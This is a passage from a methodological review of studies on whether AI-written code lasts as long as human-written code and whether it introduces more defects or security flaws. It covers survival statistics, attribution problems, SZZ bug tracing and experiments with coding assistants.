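Many rewrites aren't corrections either. In Rahman and colleagues' later study, 18.8% of the edits to lines changed only the spacing. One commit in the lingo.dev project altered 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin just to satisfy a style check. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, which counts an edit only if it changes the structure of the code, and this reduced the commit's modifications from 128 to 17. But the stricter definition would also exclude an edit that changes a discount from 0.9 to 0.8,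 which could correct an expensive mistake.

### Removal and local revision

Gurov sorted about two million lines by the first thing that happened to them:

| First event | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Deleted with the whole file | 15.3% |
| Deleted in a large edit (more than 20 lines of the file) | 10.3% |
| Deleted in a small edit | 8.2% |
| Rewritten in a small edit | 12.3% |
| Rewritten in a large edit | 5.0% |
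| Only reformatted | 2.6% |
| None before the data ended | 46.3% |

Gurov distinguishes "removal", in which a line is deleted with its file or in a large edit, from "local revision", in which somebody deletes or rewrites it in a small edit. About a quarter of the lines underwent removal and about a fifth local revision. To test whether these events differ, Gurov trained models to predict each one from what was known when the line was added. The models were scored by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order of risk, where guessing would score 0.5. Within projects, they scored 0.71 for local revision but only about 0.55 for removal. They also scored no higher than about 0.55 when any change counted as the end of a line, so combining the two events in a study would make a line's future look almost unpredictable.

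Whether a line is removed usually depends on what happens to the code around it. Of the lines in a commit that were eventually removed, two thirds disappeared together in a single later commit. When a team drops a feature, it deletes the correct lines along with the wrong ones, so a line's removal is poor evidence that anyone found a mistake in it.

A small edit is more likely to be about the line itself, but it may not correct an error. Gurov read the 40 lines with the highest predicted risk of local revision, and 37 were leftover debugging output, overlong lines, import and export lists or version numbers. Among more ordinary lines, typical revisions were small follow-ups, such as renaming a label together with its key. About 11.5% of local revisions came within a day of the line being added. Some of these could be the result of late checking, or they could just be the next step in the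 same piece of work.

Separating the events also changes which lines count as surviving. Once a developer rewrites a line, the original can no longer be deleted, so a study of how fast lines are deleted should censor it on the day of the rewrite. Gurov's earlier analysis mistakenly kept such lines under observation for an average of 1,081 days each. If the line that left the ten-line example on day 20 had been rewritten, keeping it under observation would put eight lines at risk on day 30 instead of seven, and estimated survival would be 0.80 × 6/8 = 0.60 instead of 0.57.

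The notice on Gurov's earlier paper also withdraws its median lifetime of 3.7 years, which would apply only if nobody rewrote code. It withdraws the findings that lines committed at night and lines in conditional branches had a different risk of removal, too.

### Comparing two groups of lines

Researchers usually compare groups of lines, such as AI-written and human-written ones, with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which developers modify still-unmodified lines of a given age. Suppose that on a certain day after the merge, developers change 10 in every 10,000 remaining human-written lines. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for AI-written lines means that developers change 8 in every 10,000 remaining AI-written lines at the same age. A ratio of 1 means that the rates are equal.

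Researchers usually estimate this ratio with a Cox model, which compares each line that changes with all the lines still unmodified at that age. The model gives one ratio for the whole period, which can hide a temporary difference. In Gurov's data, declarations (such as lines that introduce a variable or function) had a hazard ratio of 0.83 compared with control-flow lines, such as conditions. But developers removed declarations at about half the rate of control-flow lines in the first 90 days and at about the same rate afterwards, so 0.83 isn't correct for either period.

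Differences between projects can look like differences between AI-written and human-written code. Suppose developers change 10 in 1,000 lines a day in a busy project and 1 in 1,000 in a quiet one, regardless of who wrote the lines. If 80% of the AI-written lines but only 20% of the human-written lines are in the busy project, the average rates on the first day are 8.2 and 2.8 in 1,000. The hazard ratio would be about 2.9, although authorship makes no difference in either project.

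Such gaps between projects are realistic. Gurov found that the removal rate at the 90th percentile of projects was 12.5 times the rate at the 10th. Rahman and colleagues therefore also compare each line only with lines in the same repository, but this excludes repositories with only one kind of code. In their later study, only 31 of 215 repositories could contribute to the comparison of Devin's code with human code.

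### Many lines, few decisions

A developer can delete a 500-line file in one decision. A statistical model that treats those deletions as 500 independent observations will greatly understate the uncertainty in its estimates. In one of Rahman and colleagues' comparisons, the standard error of the log hazard ratio was 0.008 when they treated lines as independent and 0.38 when they clustered lines by repository, which allows for lines in the same project changing together. For a hazard ratio of 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.98 to 1.02 with the smaller error and from 0.47 to 2.11 with the larger one.

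Another way to account for this is to resample whole repositories. Rahman and colleagues draw repositories at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the hazard ratio, and do this 500 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which projects happen to be in the study.

Gurov tested whether fifteen features of lines were linked to removal, and only six remained significant after clustering by repository. The result about night-time commits was no longer significant. Its p-value was originally below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such a result, but it rose to 0.22 after clustering.

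Clustering changes the margin of error but doesn't stop a few very large contributions from dominating the estimate. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this in their first study with an invented repository of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody modifies those.

| What counts equally | Calculation | Modified share |
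|---|---|---|
| Each line | 10,000 ÷ 10,990 | 91% |
| Each pull request | 1 ÷ 100 | 1% |

The 91% shows how much of the added text changed, while the 1% shows what happens to a typical contribution. To get the 1%, researchers divide each line's weight by the number of lines in its pull request. The problem also occurs in real data. In the later study, a single pull request supplied 41.7% of all Devin's lines.

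Third-party and generated files can distort the figures in a similar way. Projects often store these files alongside their own code and replace them whole, which modifies thousands of lines at once. In Rahman and colleagues' later study, 46.5% of the lines from human pull requests had been modified by the end of the period covered by the data, but only 25.0% when these files were excluded. Most of the excluded lines came from one bundled file.

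### Why code stays unchanged

Code may last because it is good or, as Rahman and colleagues point out in their first study, because nobody has found its defects yet. For example, Fischer and colleagues found empty TrustManagers, which switch off a security check. An app with one of these would keep those lines for years if nobody noticed the problem.

Code can also survive because nobody uses it or works on it, so an abandoned project can have a survival rate of 100%, however bad its code is. Spinellis and colleagues originally wrote that lines in discontinued projects "die young". They changed this to say that the lines freeze after a reviewer objected that such lines are still there, "maybe in a zombie state" (PeerJ, *Review History*).

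Developers may also be afraid to change code that works. Spinellis and colleagues suggest that some old lines acquire a "don't touch" status. They found that more experienced developers tended to remove older lines, with a median correlation of 0.27 across projects. One explanation they offer is that removing such code takes experience. Experienced developers may also work more on the older parts of a project.

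Fear of changing code could even reverse the link between survival and checking. A team that accepted AI code without reading it may not understand the code well enough to risk changing it. Its lines may then last longer than those of a team that rereads its code, because rereading turns up more to correct.

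## Does AI-written code last as long as human-written code?

The idea that AI-written code doesn't last comes largely from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. Rahman and colleagues call it the "disposable code hypothesis" and derive it from GitClear's 2024 report *Coding on Copilot*, which covered about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. The share of new lines changed within two weeks (two-week churn) rose over those years, as AI assistants spread. The title of a 2025 edition, which Rahman and colleagues cite in their later paper, refers to a different trend, fourfold growth in duplicated code (code clones).

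GitClear measured churn across all the code, not separately for lines that AI tools wrote, so we can't tell from a rise in the total whether AI lines churn more than people's. Suppose a company's churn rises from 4% to 6% while AI tools come to write 30% of its new lines. If people's lines still churn at 4%, the AI lines must churn at about 10.7% (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10.7% ≈ 6%). But the total would also be 6% if both kinds of line churned at 6%, perhaps because the team had started merging unfinished work earlier.

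### Agents and people in the same projects

Pull requests from coding agents allow a more direct comparison because many are identifiable, such as by the agent's own account or a branch name beginning with `codex/`. The public dataset AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents. For their first study, Rahman and colleagues chose 215 open-source projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. They tracked the 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged pull requests, excluding third-party and generated files. The projects merged this code before August 2025, at least five months before the data ended.

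The researchers divided the agents into two groups. One group is the "supervised assistants" (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), whose work developers start and review. The other is Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks. The table gives hazard ratios within projects, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines changed later than people's.

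| Group | Each pull request counts once | Each line counts once |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

When each pull request counts equally, developers changed the agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than people's. By the end of 2025, they had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. When each line counts equally, a few huge pull requests dominate the results, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

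Agents' code had no advantage in the first 14 days, the window GitClear uses. The hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01, and developers changed 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. The advantage appeared later, and the hazard ratio was 0.65 after day 90. These results don't refute GitClear's report, because its data end in 2023, when AI-written code came mostly from completions and chatbots rather than from agents' pull requests.

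The later difference may have more to do with timing than with the code. The median merge date was 18 June for supervised assistants' pull requests and 9 April for people's, so the two groups reached the same age in different months. Comparing only code from the same project and month gave a ratio of 0.96 for supervised assistants, but the interval, 0.74 to 1.24, was too wide to tell whose code lasted longer. Among pull requests merged from mid-May onwards, even Devin's lines lasted longer than people's (a ratio of 0.61), although this comparison included only 133 of Devin's pull requests.

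Lines in test files tend to go unchanged for longer, and test files made up 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines, compared with 24.1% of people's. Adjusting for such differences between files removed about a quarter of the agents' advantage.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change again. A simple model that used only a file's size and its number of recent changes did better than models that used the words in its code. Given one file that changed and one that didn't, the simple model ranked them correctly 78% of the time, against 70% for the best of the others. So a line's chance of lasting seems to depend heavily on how often its file has changed recently.

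### Three studies with other answers

Popescu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026). According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu's team took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether its added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits kept all their lines more often than those of any of the five agents, though the differences were small.

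A commit fails this test as soon as one of its lines changes, so large commits are more likely to fail. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing, a ten-line commit has a 90% chance of surviving unchanged, and a hundred-line commit only 37%. Agents could therefore do worse just because they submit more code at once.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Like Rahman and colleagues, they compared lines within projects. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for people's lines, a difference that was not significant. But they changed agents' lines to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines.

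Both results can be true because fixes are only some of the changes. Suppose developers change 100 of 1,000 human-written lines, 25 of them to fix defects. With ratios of roughly 1.11 for all changes and 1.49 for fixes, they would change 111 of 1,000 agent-written lines, 37 of them to fix defects. The number of lines changed for other reasons would be almost the same, 75 human-written and 74 agent-written.

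Xia and Miller also found that nearly all the variation in their results came from differences between projects. Rahman and colleagues' data show the same pattern. In the weave project, developers changed 17.2% of the supervised assistants' lines and 93.2% of people's. In mini-qr, they changed 73.3% of the assistants' lines and 1.3% of people's, although the assistants' figure covers only 30 lines.

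Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, argues that the differences between agents matter more than the difference between agents and people. The study covers 37,623 pull requests, also from AIDev, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. It doesn't follow individual lines. Kraishan counted the later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most:

churn = 100 × later commits to that file ÷ lines changed by the pull request

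By this measure, Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. Much of that gap probably arises because the measure divides by the number of lines changed, and the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines while the median human one changed 52. If each were followed by three commits to the file, the measure would be 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for the person, close to the published medians, even though the files were edited equally often.

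Kraishan also looked for reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the same file, so the count may include reverts of somebody else's work.

The human baseline is also only partly matched to the agent pull requests. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that agents had also worked in, and those repositories contained 9,750 agent pull requests. But the revert rates cover 23,248 agent pull requests, so at least 58% came from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. Codex's low revert rate could partly reflect the projects where people used it.

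### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

To find out how much such choices matter, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed their own data. They varied the method of tracking lines, the files included, the definition of a change, and whether they compared code across all projects or within each one. They also varied the unit of analysis, which could be a line, a pull request, or a block of consecutive added lines. This gave 88 analyses, 44 for the supervised assistants and 44 for Devin.

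They calculated the uncertainty of each result in two ways, treating lines as independent and grouping them by project. They prefer the second. Each cell below gives the number of analyses in which agents' code lasted longer than people's, showed no significant difference, or changed sooner.

| Comparison | Lines treated as independent | Lines grouped by project |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants, across projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
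| Supervised assistants, within projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

For Devin, a researcher could reach any of the three conclusions through reasonable choices of method. Across projects, its hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request did and 1.56 when each block did. The ratios differ mainly because one pull request to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files, contained over 40% of Devin's lines. Developers changed only 4.8% of the lines in that pull request, and excluding it raises the per-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

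Requiring at least eight months of data for every pull request had a similar effect, raising Devin's ratio per line to 1.70. The increase came from excluding 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one to pdfme, not from the extra months. The ratio was almost the same when the researchers followed the remaining pull requests for only five months.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether chance could produce such results by shuffling the labels for who had written each pull request and repeating the analyses 500 times. With lines grouped by project, about a third of the shuffles produced at least as many "sooner" verdicts for Devin across projects as the real data. This doesn't establish that Devin's code lasts as long as people's, because only 31 projects contained both, and the within-project comparison could reliably detect only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. It would probably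 not detect a difference even if developers were changing Devin's lines twice as fast as people's.

The supervised assistants' result is steadier because their lines are spread more evenly across pull requests. Half of those lines came from 40 pull requests, whereas half of Devin's came from five. Developers also changed the lines in the supervised assistants' five largest pull requests about as often as the rest (20.2% and 20.1%). For Devin, they changed 5.5% of the lines in the five largest and 37.5% of the rest, so Devin's result depends on how heavily the largest pull requests are weighted. The hazard ratio for supervised assistants was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses, and fewer than one shuffle in a hundred gave as many "longer" verdicts as the real data.

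Still, this result is mainly about Copilot. When the researchers compared each agent with people in the same projects, counting each line once, only Copilot's interval excluded 1, with a ratio of 0.65. Cursor's ratio was 0.38 in this analysis but 1.81 in the first study, which counted each pull request once. Both Cursor estimates come from 44 pull requests and have very wide intervals.

### The published methods on one dataset

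Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five other studies to their data, as closely as the data allowed. Three of the five compared how long code lasts or how often it changes:

| Study | Its own result | Same method on the new data | After one further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | No significant difference overall (1.11), more fixes to agents' code (1.49) | No significant difference overall (0.92) | Ratio for fixes is 0.68 or 1.37, depending on how commits are classified; neither is significant |
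| Popescu and colleagues | People's commits keep all their lines more often than every agent's | After three weeks, 91.7% of people's lines are unchanged, 81.8% of Claude Code's, 88.6% of Devin's, 93.2% of Codex's and 96.1% of Copilot's | Within projects, only Copilot differs from people, and its lines last longer |
| Kraishan | Claude Code has the lowest churn, and Copilot's is below people's | Copilot's churn is below people's, but Claude Code's is not | Within projects, no agent differs significantly from people |

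The new data show how easily a difference between agents can disappear when researchers compare code only within the same project. They don't prove the original results wrong, because they come from different projects and dates.

Xia and Miller's result about fixes is the most sensitive, because it depends on deciding why somebody changed a line. Keyword rules classify a commit by the words in its message. The message of the lingo.dev commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines begins with "fix:", so these rules count it as a bug fix. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues found that a careless search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to commit messages.

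Three language models classified the commits for the later paper. The models agreed with a person's labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and far better than the keyword rules did. After correction for the models' mistakes, about 24% of the commits that changed each group's code were fixes, whether the code came from supervised assistants, Devin or people. Xia and Miller's own rules did much better in a check of 100 commits, so the weakness of these keyword rules doesn't show whether their figure of 1.49 is right.

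### Who makes the later changes?

The other two studies measured who maintains agents' code after a project merges it, and their results seem to conflict. *To What Extent Does Agent-Generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada et al., 2026) found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) found that 69.6% of the follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent.

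In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits that first changed lines written by agents. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. Devin, for instance, made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's lines. Agents' share was larger soon after the merge, but it never exceeded 30% in any of the researchers' main counts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a much higher share for agents, possibly because they counted only fixes made in the first 30 days.

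Devin also changed its own lines sooner than Copilot did, at a median of 2.8 days after the merge compared with 42 days. One of the researchers read 20 of these commits from each agent. Fourteen of Devin's continued the original work, by finishing the same feature or fix or doing the next item in a series, compared with six of Copilot's. An early change to an agent's code may therefore be the next step in a plan rather than a sign that somebody found a mistake.

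People probably did less than the reported 87.7% of this work themselves. The researchers identified who made each change from the account named as the commit's author, and a developer can commit an agent's work under their own name. None of the Codex pull requests they counted from early 2026 came from Codex's own account. Counting a commit as an agent's work when its message credits an agent as co-author lowers the figure to 83.7%, but this still misses agents' work that nobody labelled.

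### Code that had already passed a filter

All these comparisons start with merged code, so they leave out whatever maintainers rejected. That excludes a larger share of agent pull requests than of human ones. In the projects that met the criteria for Rahman and colleagues' first study, maintainers had merged 50% of agent pull requests (2,302 of 4,563) and 76% of human ones (2,386 of 3,132).

If maintainers review agents' pull requests more strictly than people's, the agents' merged code can last longer even when agents submit more weak code. Suppose agents and people each submit 100 pull requests, and 50 of the agents' and 35 of the people's contain weak code that would soon need rewriting. Maintainers reject 50 of the agents' pull requests, 40 of them weak, and 24 of the people's, 15 of them weak. That leaves weak code in 10 of the agents' 50 merged pull requests (20%) and 20 of the people's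 76 (26%).

These results also don't measure how long suggestions last when a developer accepts them in a private editor. Liang and colleagues found that many such suggestions disappear before there is anything to merge. Those that last until the commit usually carry no label, so a Copilot completion in a person's pull request counts as human code. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of the pull requests in their human group show visible signs that an AI tool wrote the code or the description, but they could not detect AI use that left no trace. The "human" lines come from developers' ordinary work in 2025, which for many already included AI suggestions.

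Survival also doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the code. In the example, only 20% of the agents' merged pull requests are weak because maintainers caught most of the weak ones. Another project could have the same 20% if its agent submitted 80 sound pull requests and 20 weak ones and maintainers merged them all unread. If developers later rewrite the weak code at the same pace in both projects, the survival curves will be the same.

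The review records don't settle the matter either. Kraishan found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's, yet in Rahman and colleagues' first study, both agents' lines of code lasted longer than human-written lines. Codex's users may have checked less, or they may have checked in Codex itself, where developers can review the work before opening a pull request.

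## Does accepted AI code cause more defects and vulnerabilities?

Suppose an attacker steals customer data through the search box of an online shop. To blame the theft on an accepted AI suggestion, an investigator must show that an AI tool wrote the code, that a person accepted it, that the code contains the flaw the attacker used, and that the flaw made the theft possible. If the investigator is 90% sure of each point, and the points are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

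Even a complete chain explains only one theft. To tell whether AI tools cause more defects, researchers also need to know how often people make similar mistakes in similar work without the tools.

Studies also differ in what they count. A scanner warning means a program has found a pattern that often goes with a flaw, and perhaps nobody has checked it. A confirmed vulnerability is a flaw that someone has shown an attacker could exploit. A bug fix means a developer found something worth correcting, which may be as small as a misspelt label. An incident is actual harm, such as a theft. A project can have hundreds of warnings and no incidents, so more warnings don't necessarily mean more harm.

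### Which code came from an AI tool?

Editor logs are the best evidence of which code came from AI, because they can contain both the text of a suggestion and the time the developer accepted it. Researchers who study public projects rarely have these logs, so they rely on marks that agents leave, such as the agents' own user accounts, branch names and "Co-authored-by" lines.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own account and that fewer than 2% carry any marker of AI use. A study that relied on commit messages to identify AI code would count nearly all of that work as human.

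Researchers can also train a detector to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that did this across GitHub. But when humans wrote most of the code, even an accurate detector can label a lot of human code as AI-written. Suppose AI tools wrote 200 of 1,000 files, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the other 800. It labels 180 + 80 = 260 files as AI-written, and humans wrote 80 of them (31%).

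A clear mark on a pull request still doesn't show who wrote each line. Rahman and colleagues tested this for their first survival study by reading the commits in 325 randomly chosen pull requests that the AIDev dataset attributes to agents:

| Who made the substantive changes | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| Only the agent | 67.1% |
| The agent and a person | 21.8% |
| Only a person | 6.2% |
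| Unclear | 4.9% |

The agents therefore made substantive changes in 88.9% of the pull requests, which supports the label. But in about a quarter of those cases a person had also made substantive changes, so that person could have introduced a flaw found in the merged code. The labels were also more reliable for Devin than for the other agents. Among the audited pull requests that the survival study used, the agent had made substantive changes in 98.4% of Devin's, compared with 82.8% of those from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

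Wrong labels usually make AI-written and human-written code look more alike than they are. Suppose 6% of AI-written changes and 4% of human-written changes have a defect, a ratio of 1.5. Now suppose that 15% of the changes labelled AI are really human, and 25% of those labelled human are really AI. The researcher will observe:

changes labelled AI: 0.85 × 6% + 0.15 × 4% = 5.7%

changes labelled human: 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 6% = 4.5%

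The ratio falls to 1.27, and the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2 because the two error rates together remove 40% of it. A small study could easily miss the remaining difference.

This calculation assumes that the mislabelled changes are typical of their true group, which they may not be. If people who hide their use of AI also check its code least, the changes wrongly labelled human will have more defects than other AI-written changes, and the measured gap will shrink further.

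### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Researchers also have to find out which change introduced a defect. The usual method is SZZ, named after the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Find the commits that fix bugs, using links to bug reports or words such as "fix" in the commit message.
2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
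3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix, to find the commit that last changed each of those lines.
4. Treat those commits as the source of the bug, except any that came after someone had reported it.

With AI labels on the commits, researchers can then compare how often AI-written and human-written ones introduce bugs.

The last commit to change a line may not be the one that introduced the bug, so SZZ can attribute bugs to the wrong author. Suppose an agent writes a loop with `<=` where it should have `<`, and a person later reindents the file. When somebody corrects the loop, basic SZZ traces the bug to the reindenting commit and attributes it to the person. If an agent moves a person's faulty function to another file and the search doesn't follow moved code, the bug is attributed to the agent. If agents do more than their share of a project's tidying, SZZ will attribute too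 many bugs to them.

SZZ also has trouble with bugs caused by missing code. If a function crashes because nobody checked for an empty list, the fix may only add a check. SZZ then has no changed or deleted line to trace.

In their later paper on survival, Rahman and colleagues collect evidence on the size of such errors. Changing only the algorithm that compares two versions of a file alters SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug-fix commits. Refactorings make up a sizeable share of the lines it flags, and about a third of bug reports are misclassified. These errors can change a study's conclusions. One analysis had linked 11 programming languages to defects, but researchers who repeated it, allowing for labelling errors and differences between projects, found the link for only 4 of them.

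The same steps could trace a published vulnerability to an AI tool. Public vulnerability records often link to the fix, which can help identify the commit that introduced the flaw. That commit may carry a mark showing that an AI agent was involved. This count would be a minimum, since accepted completions and pasted chatbot answers usually leave no such mark in the project.

### Flaws inside accepted suggestions

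The closest link between accepted suggestions and flaws comes from an experiment with a model from 2022. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 people, nearly all computer science students, to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are common. Half had a completion tool based on OpenAI's Codex model, an ancestor of today's coding agent of the same name. All participants had two weeks, and the editor logged which suggestions were accepted.

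Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing who had used the tool, and marked the security flaws. To find out where each flaw in the assisted group came from, they compared the finished code with the accepted suggestions, starting with the most recent. They looked for exact copies first, then for versions with an edit distance of up to 50%. They traced 564 flaws in this way:

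| Origin of the code | Share of lines | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Accepted and unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Accepted and edited | 18% | 20% |

Accepted AI suggestions made up 34% of the lines and contained 36% of the flaws, so they had almost the same number of flaws per line as the students' own code. Suggestions that students edited had slightly more flaws per line than those they left unchanged. Sandoval and colleagues note that students often changed things like variable names and left the bug in place.

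"Written by the student" covers any code that matched no suggestion, including code from a website or a suggestion the student had thoroughly rewritten. The matching also doesn't show where a mistake originated. Sandoval and colleagues followed one bug more closely, in which the program stores the address of an item's name instead of copying the name. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the address in the list is no longer valid.

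The bug ended up in 24 assisted students' code. It first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of them, and in code already in their file for the other 7. The model tended to imitate existing code, so if a student made the mistake first, later suggestions often repeated it. One student accepted ten suggestions with the bug but had only five copies in the finished file, so some must have disappeared. Another saw one suggestion with the bug, didn't accept it, and still handed in two copies. That student may have learned the mistake from the suggestion or made it independently.

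How the assisted group compares with the group that had no AI tool depends on whether flaws are counted in total, per function or per line. The assisted group had 451 serious flaws in functions that compiled, 56% more than the other group's 290. But the assisted students also completed more functions, 204 compared with 139, so the difference per function was small, 2.21 flaws against 2.09. They had slightly fewer flaws per line.

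Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the tool raised the rate of serious flaws by no more than 10%, a threshold they chose because medical researchers often use it. Their evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for those that also passed the basic tests. For a company deciding whether to adopt such a tool, the total number of flaws may matter more than the rate, because every extra flawed function gives attackers another opportunity.

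### Secure answers and edited answers

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reached a less favourable result in the same year. They gave 47 people, 85% of them students, up to two hours for a set of security-related tasks, five of which they analysed. Of these people, 33 could ask another version of Codex for help, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the share of answers with no security mistakes:

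| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The tool's users did worse on the first four tasks, but the other group had only 14 people, so one person changes its percentage by 7 points. When the researchers adjusted for experience and for the number of statistical tests they had run, the tool's effect was not statistically significant on any single task. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056. The results suggest harm but don't establish it as firmly as the paper's abstract implies.

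The tasks may explain part of the difference from the shopping-list experiment. Many mistakes in Perry's study came from the model's unsafe choice of library or method. Both studies tested how people handle memory and numbers in C, and neither found a clear overall effect on security in that language.

Perry and colleagues also compared each answer with the most similar AI output that the participant had received. They report that 87% of the secure answers "required significant edits", while the amount of editing varied widely among the less secure answers. A large edit distance could mean that a careful participant corrected the AI's code, or that the participant rejected it and wrote the answer alone.

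One participant tested AI-generated code but still submitted an insecure answer. They had asked the AI for code to sign a message, and the code it produced lacked an import statement. They identified the missing import from the error messages, wrote tests, and submitted the answer once the tests passed. The tests only checked whether the code produced correct signatures, so they missed the flaw. Similarly, running the program did not expose the insecure suggestions that Oh and colleagues had planted.

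Participants whose answers were insecure also trusted the AI more. For the task about opening files, they rated its ability to write secure code 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among those whose answers were secure. They gave these ratings after the task, so, as in Pitts and colleagues' experiment, it is unclear whether participants made mistakes because they trusted the AI or trusted it because they hadn't noticed the mistakes.

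### Scanner warnings in agents' commits

With coding agents, the evidence moves from single acceptances to commits. Baumann and colleagues used the sessions in SWE-chat, which link an agent's edits to the lines a developer committed. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. They then counted the warnings that had appeared or disappeared in the files that the commit changed:

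| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent (at least 99%) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits, those in the last row, added one warning for roughly every 2,100 lines, compared with one for every 8,300 lines in commits written entirely by a person. The paper calls these warnings vulnerabilities, but a match with a pattern doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the code.

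One Semgrep rule produced a third of all the new warnings. It flags automated workflows that refer to an outside component by a version tag, which the component's owner could later attach to different code. The risk is real but much less direct than that of a search box that lets strangers query the database. Another 13% came from a rule about how JavaScript code builds file paths. If vibe coders start new projects and set up their workflows more often, they would get more of these warnings even with the rest of their code just as safe.

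The amount of code may also distort the rates. Across all commits, Semgrep found 0.13 new warnings per 1,000 lines. If this figure pools every added line, vibe-coded commits contain at most about 6% of the lines, even allowing for rounding, although they come from 41% of the sessions. The other commits would then have to be far larger. Some may include generated files, data or copied libraries in which Semgrep finds little, which would lower the warning rate even if developers programmed no more safely.

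The gap between the last two rows is still interesting because agents wrote code in both. A person who writes part of a change may notice more of the agent's mistakes, or may be working on a more mature project. Comparing commits within one project, with generated files removed, would help separate these explanations.

### Fixes after a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether agents' merged pull requests were followed by a later pull request that had a fix label, changed at least one of the same files and reached the project within 30 days. Sharing a file doesn't mean that the later change corrected the earlier one, so two people read 50 of the pairs to judge whether the later change was a direct fix. They agreed on 45. A language model then judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked a sample of its judgments, and 54 of the 60 fixes it had reported there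 were real.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Without the verification, the study would have reported about six times as many fixes. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), or about one extra fix for every 75 merges. This is consistent with Xia and Miller's finding that developers corrected agents' lines more often.

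Random mislabelling can't explain this gap, because it would have made the two groups more alike. A bigger concern is that the study probably missed some fixes, because it searched only pull requests in AIDev. That dataset has 6,618 pull requests from people in 818 projects over six months, or about eight per project, so it probably leaves out many that people submitted.

If the dataset is missing fixes made by people, it undercounts fixes to human pull requests more than fixes to agents' pull requests, because people made 89% of the fixes the study found for the former but only 27% for the latter. If it contains only half of the fixes people made, adding the rest would raise the rate for human pull requests from 2.34% to about 4.4% and the rate for agents' from 3.68% to about 4.7%, closing most of the gap. The real share can't be calculated from these figures, but the estimate of 1.62 is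 less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

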